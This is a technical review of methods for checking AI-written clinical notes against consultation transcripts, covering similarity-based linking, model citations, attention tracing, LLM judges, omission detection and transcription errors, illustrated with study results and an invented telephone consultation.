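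cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top line multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies the vectors' lengths, so that only direction matters. A result of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. As an invented example with two numbers per vector, suppose the statement is (3, 4), one turn is (4, 3) and another turn is (5, 0). All three have length 5. The first turn scores (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 and the second scores 15 / 25 = 0.60, so the program links the statement to the first.

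In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) use this method for summaries of patient records. All three hold shares in Abstractive Health, the company that developed the tool. Their program splits the source note into sentences and computes a vector for each. It then compares each summary sentence with every sentence in its source note and keeps the best match. The summary sentence counts as "verified" if that match scores 0.70 or more, and "unverified" otherwise. The reader can still open the match for an unverified sentence.

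The label "verified" overstates what a similarity score can show. Parambath and colleagues chose the 0.70 cutoff during an internal clinical review and say they did not formally validate it. They tested the usability of the interface and its links on invented patient charts, and clinicians found the interface easy to use. The study did not measure how often the links pointed to the right sentence or whether readers caught more errors.

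The method also suits records better than conversations. A record is likely to contain a complete sentence, such as "Patient denies vomiting", that can serve as the source by itself. In the invented call, statement 2 rests on a question about vomiting and the answer "No". The question will probably score highest because it shares the statement's topic. The answer will score low against nearly everything because it has almost no content. With only one link per sentence, the clinician would then see the question without the answer and couldn't tell whether the patient had said "Yes" or "No".

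Showing only the answer would be no better, because the reader needs both turns to check the statement. A program that keeps one best match can't link to both. Parambath and colleagues chose a single match to keep the screen simple, and accepted that a summary sentence may combine several sentences of the source.

Negation is a problem even when all the evidence is in one sentence. An embedding model may place "the patient has vomited" and "the patient has not vomited" close together because they concern the same subject and share most of their words. A high similarity score then shows that the passage is relevant to the statement, but not whether it supports or contradicts it.

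Statement 6, "Omeprazole started", is a worse case. The doctor's proposal would match it very well, since it names the drug and concerns starting it. If the doctor withdrew the proposal without naming the drug, the withdrawal would score much lower and stay hidden. If the doctor did name it, as in "no, not omeprazole", the withdrawal might become the best match, and the program could then mark the statement as verified because of a turn that contradicts it. Fox and colleagues found an electrocardiogram recorded as done when the patient still had to arrange it. That statement would probably get a high score for the same reason.

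Raising the threshold would not solve this. Statement 1 paraphrases "burning in the stomach" as "epigastric burning", and the program that Parambath and colleagues describe does not convert clinical terms into a common form before comparing them. A correct paraphrase could therefore score lower than a false statement that repeats the doctor's words. Any threshold high enough to reject the false statement would then also reject the correct paraphrase.

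A developer could reduce some of these problems by embedding each question together with its answer, and by returning several passages along with the turns that follow them. Schloss and Konam provide indirect support for using more context. Taking neighbouring utterances into account improved their classifier's F1 for sorting utterances into SOAP sections by six to seven points. They expect methods that ignore context between sentences, including plain string matching, to do worse on medical conversations. Wider passages would make the clinician more likely to see the "No" or the withdrawal, but the score would still not measure whether a passage supports the statement.

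### Asking the model to cite its sources

A developer can also number the turns in the transcript and instruct the model to put the relevant numbers after each sentence of the note. This takes little engineering, and one sentence can cite several turns. But the model generates the citations the same way it generates the rest of the note, so both can contain errors.

Xie and colleagues define two scores for such citations. Citation recall is the share of sentences that the cited turns, taken together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that are needed. A cited turn counts as needed when all the turns cited for a sentence together support it, and either that turn supports the sentence by itself or the other turns do not.

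Suppose a model cites three turns for "Denies vomiting": the question, the answer "No" and a later remark about ibuprofen. Together they support the statement, so its citation recall is 1. Its citation precision is two out of three, because removing either the question or the answer would leave the statement unsupported, but removing the ibuprofen remark would not. If the model cites only the question, both scores are 0. This test is much stricter than checking whether a citation is on the right topic.

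In 2023, Xie and colleagues applied these scores to three kinds of medical text, including notes that models wrote from the *ACI-BENCH* dialogues. When the instructions contained no worked example, GPT-3.5-turbo often gave no citations or put them all at the end instead of linking them to particular sentences. GPT-4 consistently used the right format, though correctly formatted citations can still point to the wrong turn.

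Small models still often cite the wrong passages. *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested two models of seven to eight billion parameters on citing the sources of their own summaries of doctor-patient dialogues. Their citations had F1 scores of 34 and 42 against a reference set of links, compared with about 31 and 30 for random links. Almost none of the summary sentences had exactly the right set of sources.

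*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) is a detailed test of larger models, though it uses medical guidelines instead of conversations. The researchers gave 14 models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, along with the relevant sections of four guidelines. Each model had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim in its answer. A program then checked whether the quotation occurred in the source, and an LLM judge decided whether it supported the whole claim. The results for five of the models show how much the outcomes of these two checks can differ.

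| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims the quotation fully supports | Claims supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 almost never misquoted the guidelines, but its quotations fully supported little more than a third of its claims. Most of the other claims were partly supported. For example, the model wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks of gestation. The quotation included the drug, the dose and the purpose, but did not say when to start.

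For the last column, the judge searched the rest of what the model had read for the missing evidence. It found enough to raise Claude Opus 5's score from 37.1% to 85.1%, so most of these claims did have a source, but the model had quoted too little of it. Zhang and colleagues also told the models to make their quotations cover every point of a claim. This helped most of the models somewhat, but a gap remained.

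The judge seems reliable for this purpose. It agreed well with two human annotators on 70 cases (Cohen's kappa of 0.86 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), although both annotators were authors of the study. Sentence length explains part of the difference between models, because longer sentences contain more to support and the Claude models wrote more of them. But the Claude models scored below GPT-5.4 even on sentences of similar length.

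It's hard to say whether an AI scribe would do better or worse. Statements in notes are often shorter than answers about guidelines, which should help. But guidelines are written in complete sentences, while the support for a statement in a note may be spread across a question, a one-word answer and a correction two minutes later. A model that quotes too little from a guideline might well quote "most days" from the invented call and leave out the turn that mentions ibuprofen.

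Stricter instructions can make some of these failures detectable. *AegisVox* (2026), a system for processing long medical recordings, first extracts a fixed list of clinical facts, each with an identifier and a source quotation. The model that writes the note must cite at least one identifier for each item and copy the first cited fact's quotation exactly, including punctuation. The instructions also require it to keep the final version of any corrected information, which statement 6 fails to do.

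A simple program can reject invented quotations by checking that each one is an exact copy of text in the conversation, but it can't tell whether the model followed the instruction about corrections. The item displays only the first fact's quotation, so if a question and its answer were stored as two facts, only one of them would appear.

Another option is to have a second model, or a second request to the same model, look for the source of each sentence after it is written. The 2026 ArchEHR-QA competition tested this on patient records. *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) reports that the competition had 167 cases, each with a patient's question, a clinical note divided into numbered sentences, and a clinician's answer. One task was to link each sentence of the answer to the note sentences that supported it. *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) reports that the best F1 was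 81.5 and the best precision was 88.0.

In another task in the same competition, systems used the question to find the smallest set of note sentences that would support an answer, and the best score was only 63.7. The two tasks differ in other ways, but having the finished sentence plausibly makes its source easier to find. In one respect, the competition is easier than linking a generated draft, because a clinician's answer is less likely to contain an invented finding. A program that links a scribe's draft must also handle invented statements such as "abdomen soft and non-tender", for which the correct output is no link.

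### Reading the model's attention weights

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce each token, it uses a mechanism called attention, which calculates how much weight to give each earlier token. A model has many layers, each with several attention heads, and every head has its own set of weights.

Yan and colleagues propose ClinTrace, a method that turns these weights into links. It takes as input the source text and the weights that the model computes while writing, and it needs no training or second model. It first divides the source into sentences, and then takes the following steps.

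**Pooling.** Let *A*(*l*, *h*, *t*, *i*) be the weight that head *h* in layer *l* gives to source token *i* while the model produces output token *t*. With *L* layers and *H* heads in each, ClinTrace takes the plain average:

*ā*(*t*, *i*) = (1 / *LH*) × Σ *A*(*l*, *h*, *t*, *i*), summed over all layers and heads

**Source assignment.** For each source sentence *S*, it adds up the pooled weights of the tokens in that sentence:

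*w*(*t*, *S*) = Σ *ā*(*t*, *i*), summed over all tokens *i* in *S*

It assigns output token *t* to the source sentence with the largest total. That largest total is also the token's confidence, *c*(*t*).

**Citation.** An output sentence of *N* tokens cites *S* if the share of its tokens assigned to *S* reaches a threshold *τ*:

(number of tokens assigned to *S*) / *N* ≥ *τ*

The groundedness score *φ* combines the confidences of all the tokens in the output sentence, for example by taking their mean or maximum. A low score means the model spread its attention thinly, which Yan and colleagues treat as a warning that the sentence may lack support.

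The following toy case uses invented numbers for an output sentence of five tokens and a source with two relevant sentences, s1 and s2.

| Output token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned source | s1 | s1 | s1 | s2 | s2 |
| Confidence | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Three of the five tokens belong to s1 (a share of 0.6) and two belong to s2 (0.4). The sentence cites both at a threshold of 0.4, but only s1 at 0.5. The mean groundedness score is (0.04 + 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.01) / 5 = 0.03. Real scores are about this small, so they are only useful for comparing sentences from the same model.

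ClinTrace's formulas may make it difficult to link statements to short answers. ClinTrace adds up the weights within each source sentence, so a long sentence has more tokens adding to its total than the single word "No". In the toy case, even if one of the five output tokens were assigned to "No", its share of 0.2 would fall below the threshold. The link for "Denies vomiting" could then show only the question, as with similarity.

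#### How accurate the links are

Yan and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Oracle Health tested ClinTrace on 1,405 text-only dialogues from online consultations and 1,603 radiology reports. They used Qwen3-8B, a general model, and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, which has had further training on medical data. On the dialogues, the links reached an F1 of 88.5 with Qwen3 and 94.1 with HuatuoGPT. The abstract's 88% for dialogue is therefore the Qwen3 result. Elsewhere, the paper reports scores over 90% on both kinds of text, which for dialogue is true only with HuatuoGPT.

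F1 gives credit for partly correct sets of links. ClinTrace found exactly the right set for 61% of the dialogue summary sentences from Qwen3 and 58% of those from HuatuoGPT. The other sets were missing a source or included an extra one.

"Right" here means that the links matched those chosen by another language model, Claude Opus 4.6. Yan and colleagues checked 100 random items by hand and describe the agreement as consistent with earlier studies, but give no figure. They told Claude to include any source passage that a sentence "directly references, paraphrases, or depends on". This definition of a source is reasonable, but a passage can meet it without supporting the sentence. For example, the doctor's proposal of omeprazole would qualify as a source for "Omeprazole started", although it doesn't show that the patient started taking it.

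ClinTrace did far better than the alternatives in the same test, none of which scored above 42 on the dialogues. The similarity methods among them used the models' own text encoders and CLIP, which was built to match images with captions, and neither is a natural choice for comparing clinical sentences. The test shows that attention carries information about sources, but it doesn't show how ClinTrace would compare with a good sentence embedding model or with citations from a much larger model.

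#### Whether low attention reveals unsupported sentences

Yan and colleagues then tested whether the groundedness score could detect unfaithful sentences. Claude again labeled the sentences, counting one as faithful only if the source supported all of it. By that standard, about 38% of each model's sentences were unfaithful across dialogues and radiology reports combined.

They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For comparison, they scored each sentence by its similarity to the closest source sentence, this time with a proper sentence embedding model.

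| Score | HuatuoGPT | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness from attention | 0.767 | 0.586 |
| Similarity to the closest source sentence | 0.764 | 0.697 |

Attention was no better than similarity for HuatuoGPT and clearly worse for Qwen3, but it adds almost no computation because the attention weights already exist. The attention figures may be slightly too high, because Yan and colleagues report whichever way of combining the token confidences worked best for each model, which was the mean for HuatuoGPT and the maximum for Qwen3. Taking the mean for Qwen3 gave 0.518, which is close to guessing.

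They suggest that medical training gives a model more orderly attention. This is a guess, because the comparison includes only one model of each kind and the two also differ in other ways.

A scribe could hold back the sentences with the lowest scores and ask the clinician to review them. Withholding the lowest-scoring 20% of HuatuoGPT's sentences raised the faithful share of the rest from 61.7% to 72.6%. Of the 3,000 sentences, 1,150 were unfaithful. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that the 600 withheld sentences include about 490 unfaithful ones and 110 faithful ones, while about 660 unfaithful sentences remain among the other 2,400.

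About four in five flags are correct, which is a good rate, but they catch only around 43% of the unfaithful sentences. More than a quarter of the unflagged sentences a clinician would see still contain something the source doesn't fully support. Withholding 60% of the output leaves about one in five of the remaining sentences unfaithful. For Qwen3, withholding a moderate amount raised the faithful share only from 62.2% to about 64% or 65%.

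Yan and colleagues give examples of how summary sentences score, all from Qwen3. In one dialogue, a patient reports weight gain and infertility, and the doctor diagnoses acanthosis nigricans, a skin condition. The summary's first sentence repeats the patient's complaints and scores 0.027. The last sentence says that the condition is often linked to polycystic ovary syndrome, which might explain the infertility. Nobody in the dialogue mentioned the syndrome, and this sentence has the lowest score, 0.016.

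Position in the text may explain part of that pattern. Yan and colleagues note that a model's attention to the source tends to decrease as it writes more, and in their dialogue examples the invented reasoning comes at the end. Ranking the sentences by position would have been a useful comparison, but the study compares the score only with similarity and chance.

That caveat does not apply to another example. According to a radiology report, fluid around the right lung has decreased and fluid around the left is unchanged. The generated summary merges these findings into "stable or decreased", and that sentence scores 0.022, the same as the fully supported sentence after it. The model paid attention to the right passages but combined them badly. "Omeprazole started" would probably also score like a supported statement, because a model that writes it is likely to be drawing heavily on the doctor's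 proposal.

Using attention also restricts who can do the checking, because the attention weights are available only while the model runs and only to whoever runs it. A vendor could build ClinTrace into its own scribe, but a hospital that receives only finished notes could not add it afterwards.

Yan and colleagues found that when ClinTrace's links for a HuatuoGPT sentence matched the reference exactly, the sentence was fully faithful 63% of the time, compared with 42% when they did not match. More than a third of the correctly linked sentences therefore still said something that the source did not fully support. This is a looser connection than Yan and colleagues suggest when they describe correct links, groundedness and faithfulness as three views of the same signal.

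## Deciding whether the linked passage supports the statement

Once a statement has a link, a judge decides what the linked text establishes. The judge receives one statement and some text from the conversation, and returns a verdict of "supported", "contradicted" or "not addressed". The last verdict means that the text neither supports nor contradicts the statement.

The invented telephone call supports statement 2 (denies vomiting), contradicts statement 6 (omeprazole started) and does not address statement 5 (abdomen soft and non-tender). Statements 5 and 6 are both unsupported, but the difference matters to the doctor correcting the draft. The software can show the turn that contradicts a statement, but if nobody addressed the statement, there is no turn to show and the doctor has to work out whether the finding came from somewhere else.

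### From entailment classifiers to LLM judges

The early programs for this job were entailment classifiers, fairly small language models trained on many pairs of sentences that people had labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither. Given a new pair, the model returned a probability for each label. The training pairs were short, so these classifiers performed poorly on long documents. SummaC (Laban et al., 2022), a method for checking summaries, addressed this by splitting both texts, comparing the pieces pair by pair and keeping the strongest match. If each turn is a separate piece, statement 2 would fail, because neither the question nor the "No" alone entails that the patient denied vomiting.

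The prompt for an LLM judge contains the statement, the text to check it against, a definition of each verdict and a format for the answer. The judge can read several turns together, recognise "epigastric" as a translation of a patient's everyday words and give a reason for its verdict. Developers can switch between a strict and a lenient standard by rewriting a sentence of the prompt.

LLM judges can agree with people about as well as people agree with one another, though that agreement can be modest. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) used an LLM judge to assess claims that other models had made about hospital records. Two of the three researchers also labelled 100 of these claims, choosing from the same three verdicts as the judge. They agreed with each other on 64% of the claims (Cohen's kappa 0.44), and the judge's kappa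 with each of them averaged 0.49.

When a claim was that the source did not mention something, the annotators marked it as supported only if that was true. A judge could test a scribe's "not documented" the same way instead of accepting it automatically.

### One passage or the whole transcript

The right verdict can change with how much text the judge reads. If the link for statement 6 contains only the doctor's proposal of omeprazole, a lenient judge could well accept the statement, since doctors often start a drug by proposing it and hearing no objection. The withdrawal follows immediately in the invented call, but in a real consultation it might come ten minutes later, and a judge who also read a few neighbouring turns would still miss it.

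A short passage is even less useful for a verdict of "not addressed". A judge that reads one irrelevant turn beside statement 5 can conclude only that this turn doesn't mention the abdomen, and must read the whole conversation to conclude that nobody mentioned it. In the guideline test by Zhang and colleagues, about three quarters of the Claude Opus 5 claims that failed when checked against their own quotation passed once the judge searched the rest of the source.

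Reading the whole transcript avoids both problems in principle, but it makes the evidence harder to find. Most of a consultation is irrelevant to any given statement, and the model may have to find a one-word answer or a half-sentence retraction. It also takes more computation, because the model must either reread the transcript for every statement or judge the entire note in one request. A developer can combine the two methods by checking each statement against its linked passage first, then checking those that fail against the full transcript. Every medicine, test and referral in the plan should also be checked against the full transcript, even if it passed, because those are the statements that a later change of mind would affect.

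*AgenticSum* shows how the choice of source text can cause problems after the verdict. Its checker compares each sentence with the complete source, but the model that then corrects the draft reads only the source sentences with the highest attention scores. Because each sentence is scored separately, the shortened source could include the proposal of omeprazole but omit its withdrawal. The checker could still flag statement 6, but the correcting model would not have the text that explains the flag.

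### VeriFact

VeriFact, a system from Stanford, has to judge against selected passages because its source is the patient's health record, which can be far longer than a transcript. It was not built for conversations. It works in four steps:

1. A program cuts the text to be checked into chunks of at most 128 tokens, at points where the subject seems to change.
2. It splits each chunk into sentences, or has a language model rewrite the chunk as simple claims that each relate one subject to one object.
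3. For each of these statements, it retrieves relevant material from the patient's other notes.
4. An LLM judge reads the statement and the retrieved material, and returns a label and an explanation.

The labels differ slightly from the three verdicts above. "Supported" requires full support, and "Not Addressed" means the record does not mention the matter. "Not Supported" covers both contradictions and statements that are only partly right, so a statement with the wrong dose gets the same label as one that affirms something the patient denied.

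Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) describe the test data in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*. They selected 100 patients from a Boston hospital's records for 2001 to 2012 and collected two accounts of each patient's last stay, one by a clinician and one by Llama 3.1 70B. They split these accounts into 13,070 statements. Three clinicians compared each statement with the patient's notes, and the majority decided the label. When all three disagreed, other clinicians chose the label.

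At best, VeriFact matched these final labels for 92.7% of statements, according to *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of a study that *NEJM AI* published online in December 2025. The highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the program was better than the clinicians. VeriFact was compared with labels from which voting had removed many individual mistakes, while each clinician was compared with another clinician, who could also be wrong.

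A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each clinician matches the settled label with probability *p*, their mistakes are independent, and there are only two labels. Two clinicians then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Setting this to 0.885 gives a *p* of about 0.94, and a third label barely changes the result. On these assumptions, clinicians who agree with each other 88.5% of the time would each match the settled label about 94% of the time, slightly more often than VeriFact. It is fairer to say that VeriFact does about as well as one clinician, which is still useful in a program that can check every statement.

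The clinicians' accounts contained a greater share of statements that the record could not support. Chung and colleagues attribute this to the clinicians' other sources, such as bedside discussions and ward notes that are missing from the data. It is uncertain how far the 92.7% would carry over to conversations, where the evidence for one statement can be spread over several turns.

### What a flag is worth when errors are rare

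Percentage agreement is also a poor guide to how a checker will perform on notes that are mostly correct. For example, a checker might review 1,000 statements, 15 of them unsupported, and catch 80% of the unsupported ones while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Supported | 49 | 936 | 985 |
| Total | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

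Only 12 of the 61 flags are right, about one in five. The checker still gives the correct verdict on 948 of the 1,000 statements, an accuracy of 94.8%. A program that never flagged anything would be 98.5% accurate but catch no errors.

If a note contains about 27 statements, these 1,000 would come from 37 notes. The doctor would see one or two flags per note, and four out of five would be false alarms. After a few weeks, many doctors would probably stop reading the flags.

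Catching every unsupported statement would do little to change that, since it would add only three correct flags. Reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would leave about ten false alarms, and more than half of the flags would then be correct. The share of unsupported statements matters just as much. About four in five flags from Yan and colleagues' attention scores were correct, but 38% of the sentences in their test were unfaithful. On notes with few errors, a much smaller share of the method's flags would be correct.

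### Whether a panel of models beats one

Having several models vote is one way to reduce false alarms, because the others may not repeat one model's mistake. Jang and colleagues tested this on 200 summaries of hospital stays, half written by clinicians and half by models. Each system had to mark every phrase that the doctor's account of the stay did not support and explain why. Medical experts had already marked the real errors.

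The researchers compared a single model with three arrangements of several copies of it. In the panel, copies acting as a diagnostician, a pharmacist and a general fact-checker worked separately, and a moderator kept only the errors that at least two of them had marked. In the debate, three copies exchanged answers over two rounds, each updating its own after reading the others'. In the hierarchy, three copies proposed answers, three more improved them, and a final copy combined the results.

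GPT-5.4-mini had an F1 of 0.415 alone and 0.497 in its best group arrangement, the highest of any system on this task. A group can therefore beat a single model at finding unsupported text, but an F1 of about 0.5 still means many missed errors, many false alarms or both. Part of the gain may come from the extra computation, since Jang and colleagues compared the groups with a single call to the model. They cite earlier work in which one model recovered much of the benefit of debate when it could make as many attempts as the group.

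Groups of agents did not generally give more reliable reasons than a single model. Jang and colleagues compared a group with a single model 36 times across this task and two question-answering tasks. In 12 of those comparisons, the rate of unsupported or contradictory claims in the reasoning showed a statistically significant change. It fell in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in eight, spread over the other three models. Increasing the group size from three agents to seven made almost no difference. Using a stronger model as the final agent usually helped much more. When GPT-5.4-mini replaced Llama-3.2-3B in that role, the share of claims that contradicted the source fell from 36% to 13% on the detection task.

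The panel's voting rule can also discard correct flags. In the invented call, if only the pharmacist notices that the doctor withdrew omeprazole, the moderator will discard the flag because it is instructed to treat a lone flag as a false alarm. Although each model is given a speciality, requiring two votes makes the panel less likely to catch errors that only a specialist would notice.

### Using the verdicts to correct the writer

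The model that wrote the draft can also use a checker's flags to revise it. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) tried this with summaries that explain a hospital stay to the patient, again using records as the source. A detector marks suspect words and the model revises the draft. This cycle repeats until the detector finds nothing more or the process reaches a set limit.

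The first and revised drafts then served as training examples to teach the model to prefer the revised one. After this training, the model writes its summary in one go, without the detector. Clinicians counted the errors in each summary without knowing which method had produced it. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Unsupported | Contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft only | 21 | 8 | 29 |
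| Revision without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revision with a concept-matching detector | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Revision with an LLM detector | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Training on revised drafts | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Asking the model to revise without telling it where the errors were did not reduce the total number of errors. The LLM detector cut that number by 24% and training cut it by 48%, but training reduced only unsupported content, and the number of contradictions stayed at eight.

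The detector behind the training examples may explain this. It matches clinical concepts in the summary with those in the source, so it easily detects a drug that the source never mentions. It would pass "Omeprazole started" because the doctor mentioned omeprazole. But this doesn't explain the whole table, since revision with the same detector left only one contradiction. The counts are small, so chance may account for much of the pattern.

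Some models also cannot use feedback about their errors. When Jang and colleagues showed models their own flagged errors and asked them to try again, GPT-5.4-mini reduced its contradictions of the source by 22%, while Llama-3.2-3B showed no measurable improvement on any type of error. In an automatic loop, a false alarm may also lead the model to delete a correct statement, and the checker will not find that omission on its next pass.

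### Why checking the note cannot reveal an omission

All of these methods start from the note, so no judge receives the missing advice to stop ibuprofen as a statement to check. If the doctor corrected all seven statements, every one would pass, but the advice would still be missing. Giving the judge the whole note and asking whether anything is missing does not tell it what to look for.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how badly judges do at this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion to their audit of three commercial scribes. They work for Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and they designed one of the remedies they recommend. They have released the prompts and test notes, so others can repeat the main experiments.

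The researchers first needed notes with known omissions. Public collections pair consultations with notes written by clinicians, but all 98 notes they audited differed materially from the transcripts. They therefore had a model list the facts in each transcript and repaired the note to match the list. They then copied the repaired notes and introduced one fault into each copy. In the main test, 293 copies lacked a fact and 202 contained an added or altered one. Facts were hard to remove because notes repeat them, and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed verification.

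The eight judges in the main comparison all used the same model. They differed in whether the prompt asked about support alone or also about completeness, whether the answer was a yes or no or a score from 0 to 10, and whether the judge answered once or eight times. Fox and colleagues measured how often a judge rated the faulty note below its clean twin:

paired score = (pairs in the right order + half of the ties) / all pairs

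On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. A clinic would get worse results, because it has no clean version of the same note for comparison. On single notes, the judge with the best paired score flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One of the yes-or-no judges caught 42% of the omissions, but it also flagged 32% of the clean notes.

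Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. The prompt for Composo's production judge included an instruction that omissions are not errors, and deleting it slightly lowered the catch rate. Replacing it with an explicit request to report omissions raised the catch rate from 13.1% to 25.6%, but the judge flagged 12.1% of clean notes with either wording.

The "near chance" result, however, comes from eight fairly cheap judges that could not reason before answering. When Fox and colleagues let one of them reason first, its paired score for omissions on a smaller set of notes rose from 0.57 to 0.67. A judge from Google's Gemini family scored 0.68 on omissions in the main test and caught about 20% of them, with a false alarm rate below 4%. It scored much higher, 0.96, on added or altered content. A stronger model seems to reduce the difficulty with omissions without removing it.

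### Two remedies that begin with the conversation

Replacing one open question with many specific ones helped most. The checker lists the facts in the conversation and looks for each in the note, instead of asking whether anything is missing. For the invented call, the list would include "doctor advised stopping ibuprofen", which a judge can look for in the note and see is missing.

The first remedy is a pipeline of separate model calls:

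1. One call lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note. It found about 39 per consultation.
2. Another removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity. About 38 remained.
3. A judge marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent in the note, and the pipeline looks again at any that seem absent.
4. The program flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

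Fox and colleagues also tried averaging the verdicts into a coverage score, but one missing fact among 38 hardly changes the average. Clean notes averaged 0.953 and notes with an omission averaged 0.929. On a smaller set of notes, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of omissions, while a threshold on the average caught 7.6% with the same rate of false alarms.

The second remedy does everything in one call. An automatic prompt optimiser, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better, had produced an instruction to list the transcript's facts and then check them one by one. The prompt helped little until the researchers gave the model room to reason. The model then scored most clean notes at exactly 10 out of 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored lower. They took the majority of three runs as the final verdict.

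| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes missing a critical fact that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| What the clinician receives | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation | A score below 10 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

The single prompt catches more omissions than the pipeline at about a tenth of the cost, though both miss most notes with an omission. A score of 9 from the single prompt doesn't show what is missing, so the doctor has to reread the whole note. The pipeline can identify a specific omission, such as a clindamycin allergy that the note does not record, which the doctor can check in seconds.

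The pipeline and the single prompt do worst when a fact missing from one part of the note still appears in another. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four. This is partly reasonable, since the information is still in the note. But the remaining mention was usually under a different heading, and a colleague who reads only the plan could miss advice that appears only in the history.

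The pipeline cannot replace the check that starts from the note. An invented finding such as "abdomen soft and non-tender" leaves every real fact in place, so it does not lower the coverage score. That score reached only 0.66 on added or altered content, below all eight ordinary judges. The single prompt does not have this weakness and scored 0.98 on the same content.

### Why the thresholds failed on real notes

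Fox and colleagues then ran both remedies, with the same rules, on 261 notes from the commercial scribes. In their earlier audit, they had confirmed an omission in 87 of these notes and found no error of any kind in the other 174.

| | Omissions caught, test notes | False alarms, test notes | Omissions caught, real notes | False alarms, real notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
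| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Catch rates rose, but false alarm rates rose seven- or eightfold. The clean test notes were unusually complete because the researchers had repaired them to match the list of facts. Real notes leave out many things, some of them reasonably. The pipeline checked about as many facts per note in both sets, but it judged an average of 2.0 facts absent from each real note and 1.1 from each test note. The single prompt's rule depended on clean notes scoring exactly 10. At least 90% of the clean test notes did in each run, but only 56% of the real notes without a known error did.

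Some of these false alarms may be correct, since the audit could have missed omissions in the 174 notes. The actual false alarm rates are therefore probably lower than the table suggests, by an unknown amount. The pipeline flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a verified omission, and in 34 of those 45 it appeared to identify the same missing fact as the audit, judging by shared words.

When Fox and colleagues reset the single prompt's threshold on the real notes to flag only scores below 8, its false alarm rate fell to 5.2% and its catch rate to 32.2%. They chose that threshold on the same notes they used to measure it, so it may do worse on new ones. They did not reset the pipeline's rule. The right threshold also depends on the scribe product. With the original rule, the single prompt's false alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes, so a clinic would have to check a sample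 of its own scribe's notes by hand before using the prompt.

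## Errors already present in the transcript

The checks described so far compare the note with a transcript and assume the transcript is accurate. In the invented telephone call, the patient's answer about drug allergies was inaudible. If the speech recogniser had written "None" there, statement 4 (no known drug allergies) would link to a clear question and answer, and both a strict and a lenient judge would accept it, even if the patient had said "penicillin".

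A checker may also flag a correct statement as an error. If the recogniser garbles a drug name and the language model corrects it from context, the note is right but the transcript doesn't support it.

### Misheard words

Developers usually measure a transcript's accuracy by its word error rate. They compare it with a careful human transcript of *N* words and count the substituted words (*S*), the missing words (*D*) and the extra words (*I*):

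word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Word error rate counts every word equally. In a 2,000-word consultation, omitting an "um" from the transcript raises the rate by 0.05 percentage points, the same as omitting the "not" from "I do not have chest pain".

Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, asked two clinicians to compare 298 patient utterances with their automatic transcriptions and judge whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate and the other standard measures correlated poorly with the clinicians' ratings. The researchers also built an LLM judge, which matched the clinicians' agreed ratings in 90% of 50 test cases. The judge needs a correct transcript to compare against, so it can help a hospital choose a speech recogniser but can't find errors in a live consultation.

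A small rise in word errors can make outputs much less safe. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added background noise to recordings of 272 simulated consultations and processed the clean and noisy versions with the same software. Steady noise, such as office or traffic noise, raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of outputs that an LLM judge rated unsafe. In one transcript, the three or four flights of stairs a patient could climb before feeling breathless became "three or four steps". Other transcripts changed two hours of intense pain to two days and recorded that a patient had seen a circular rash when the patient had said the opposite.

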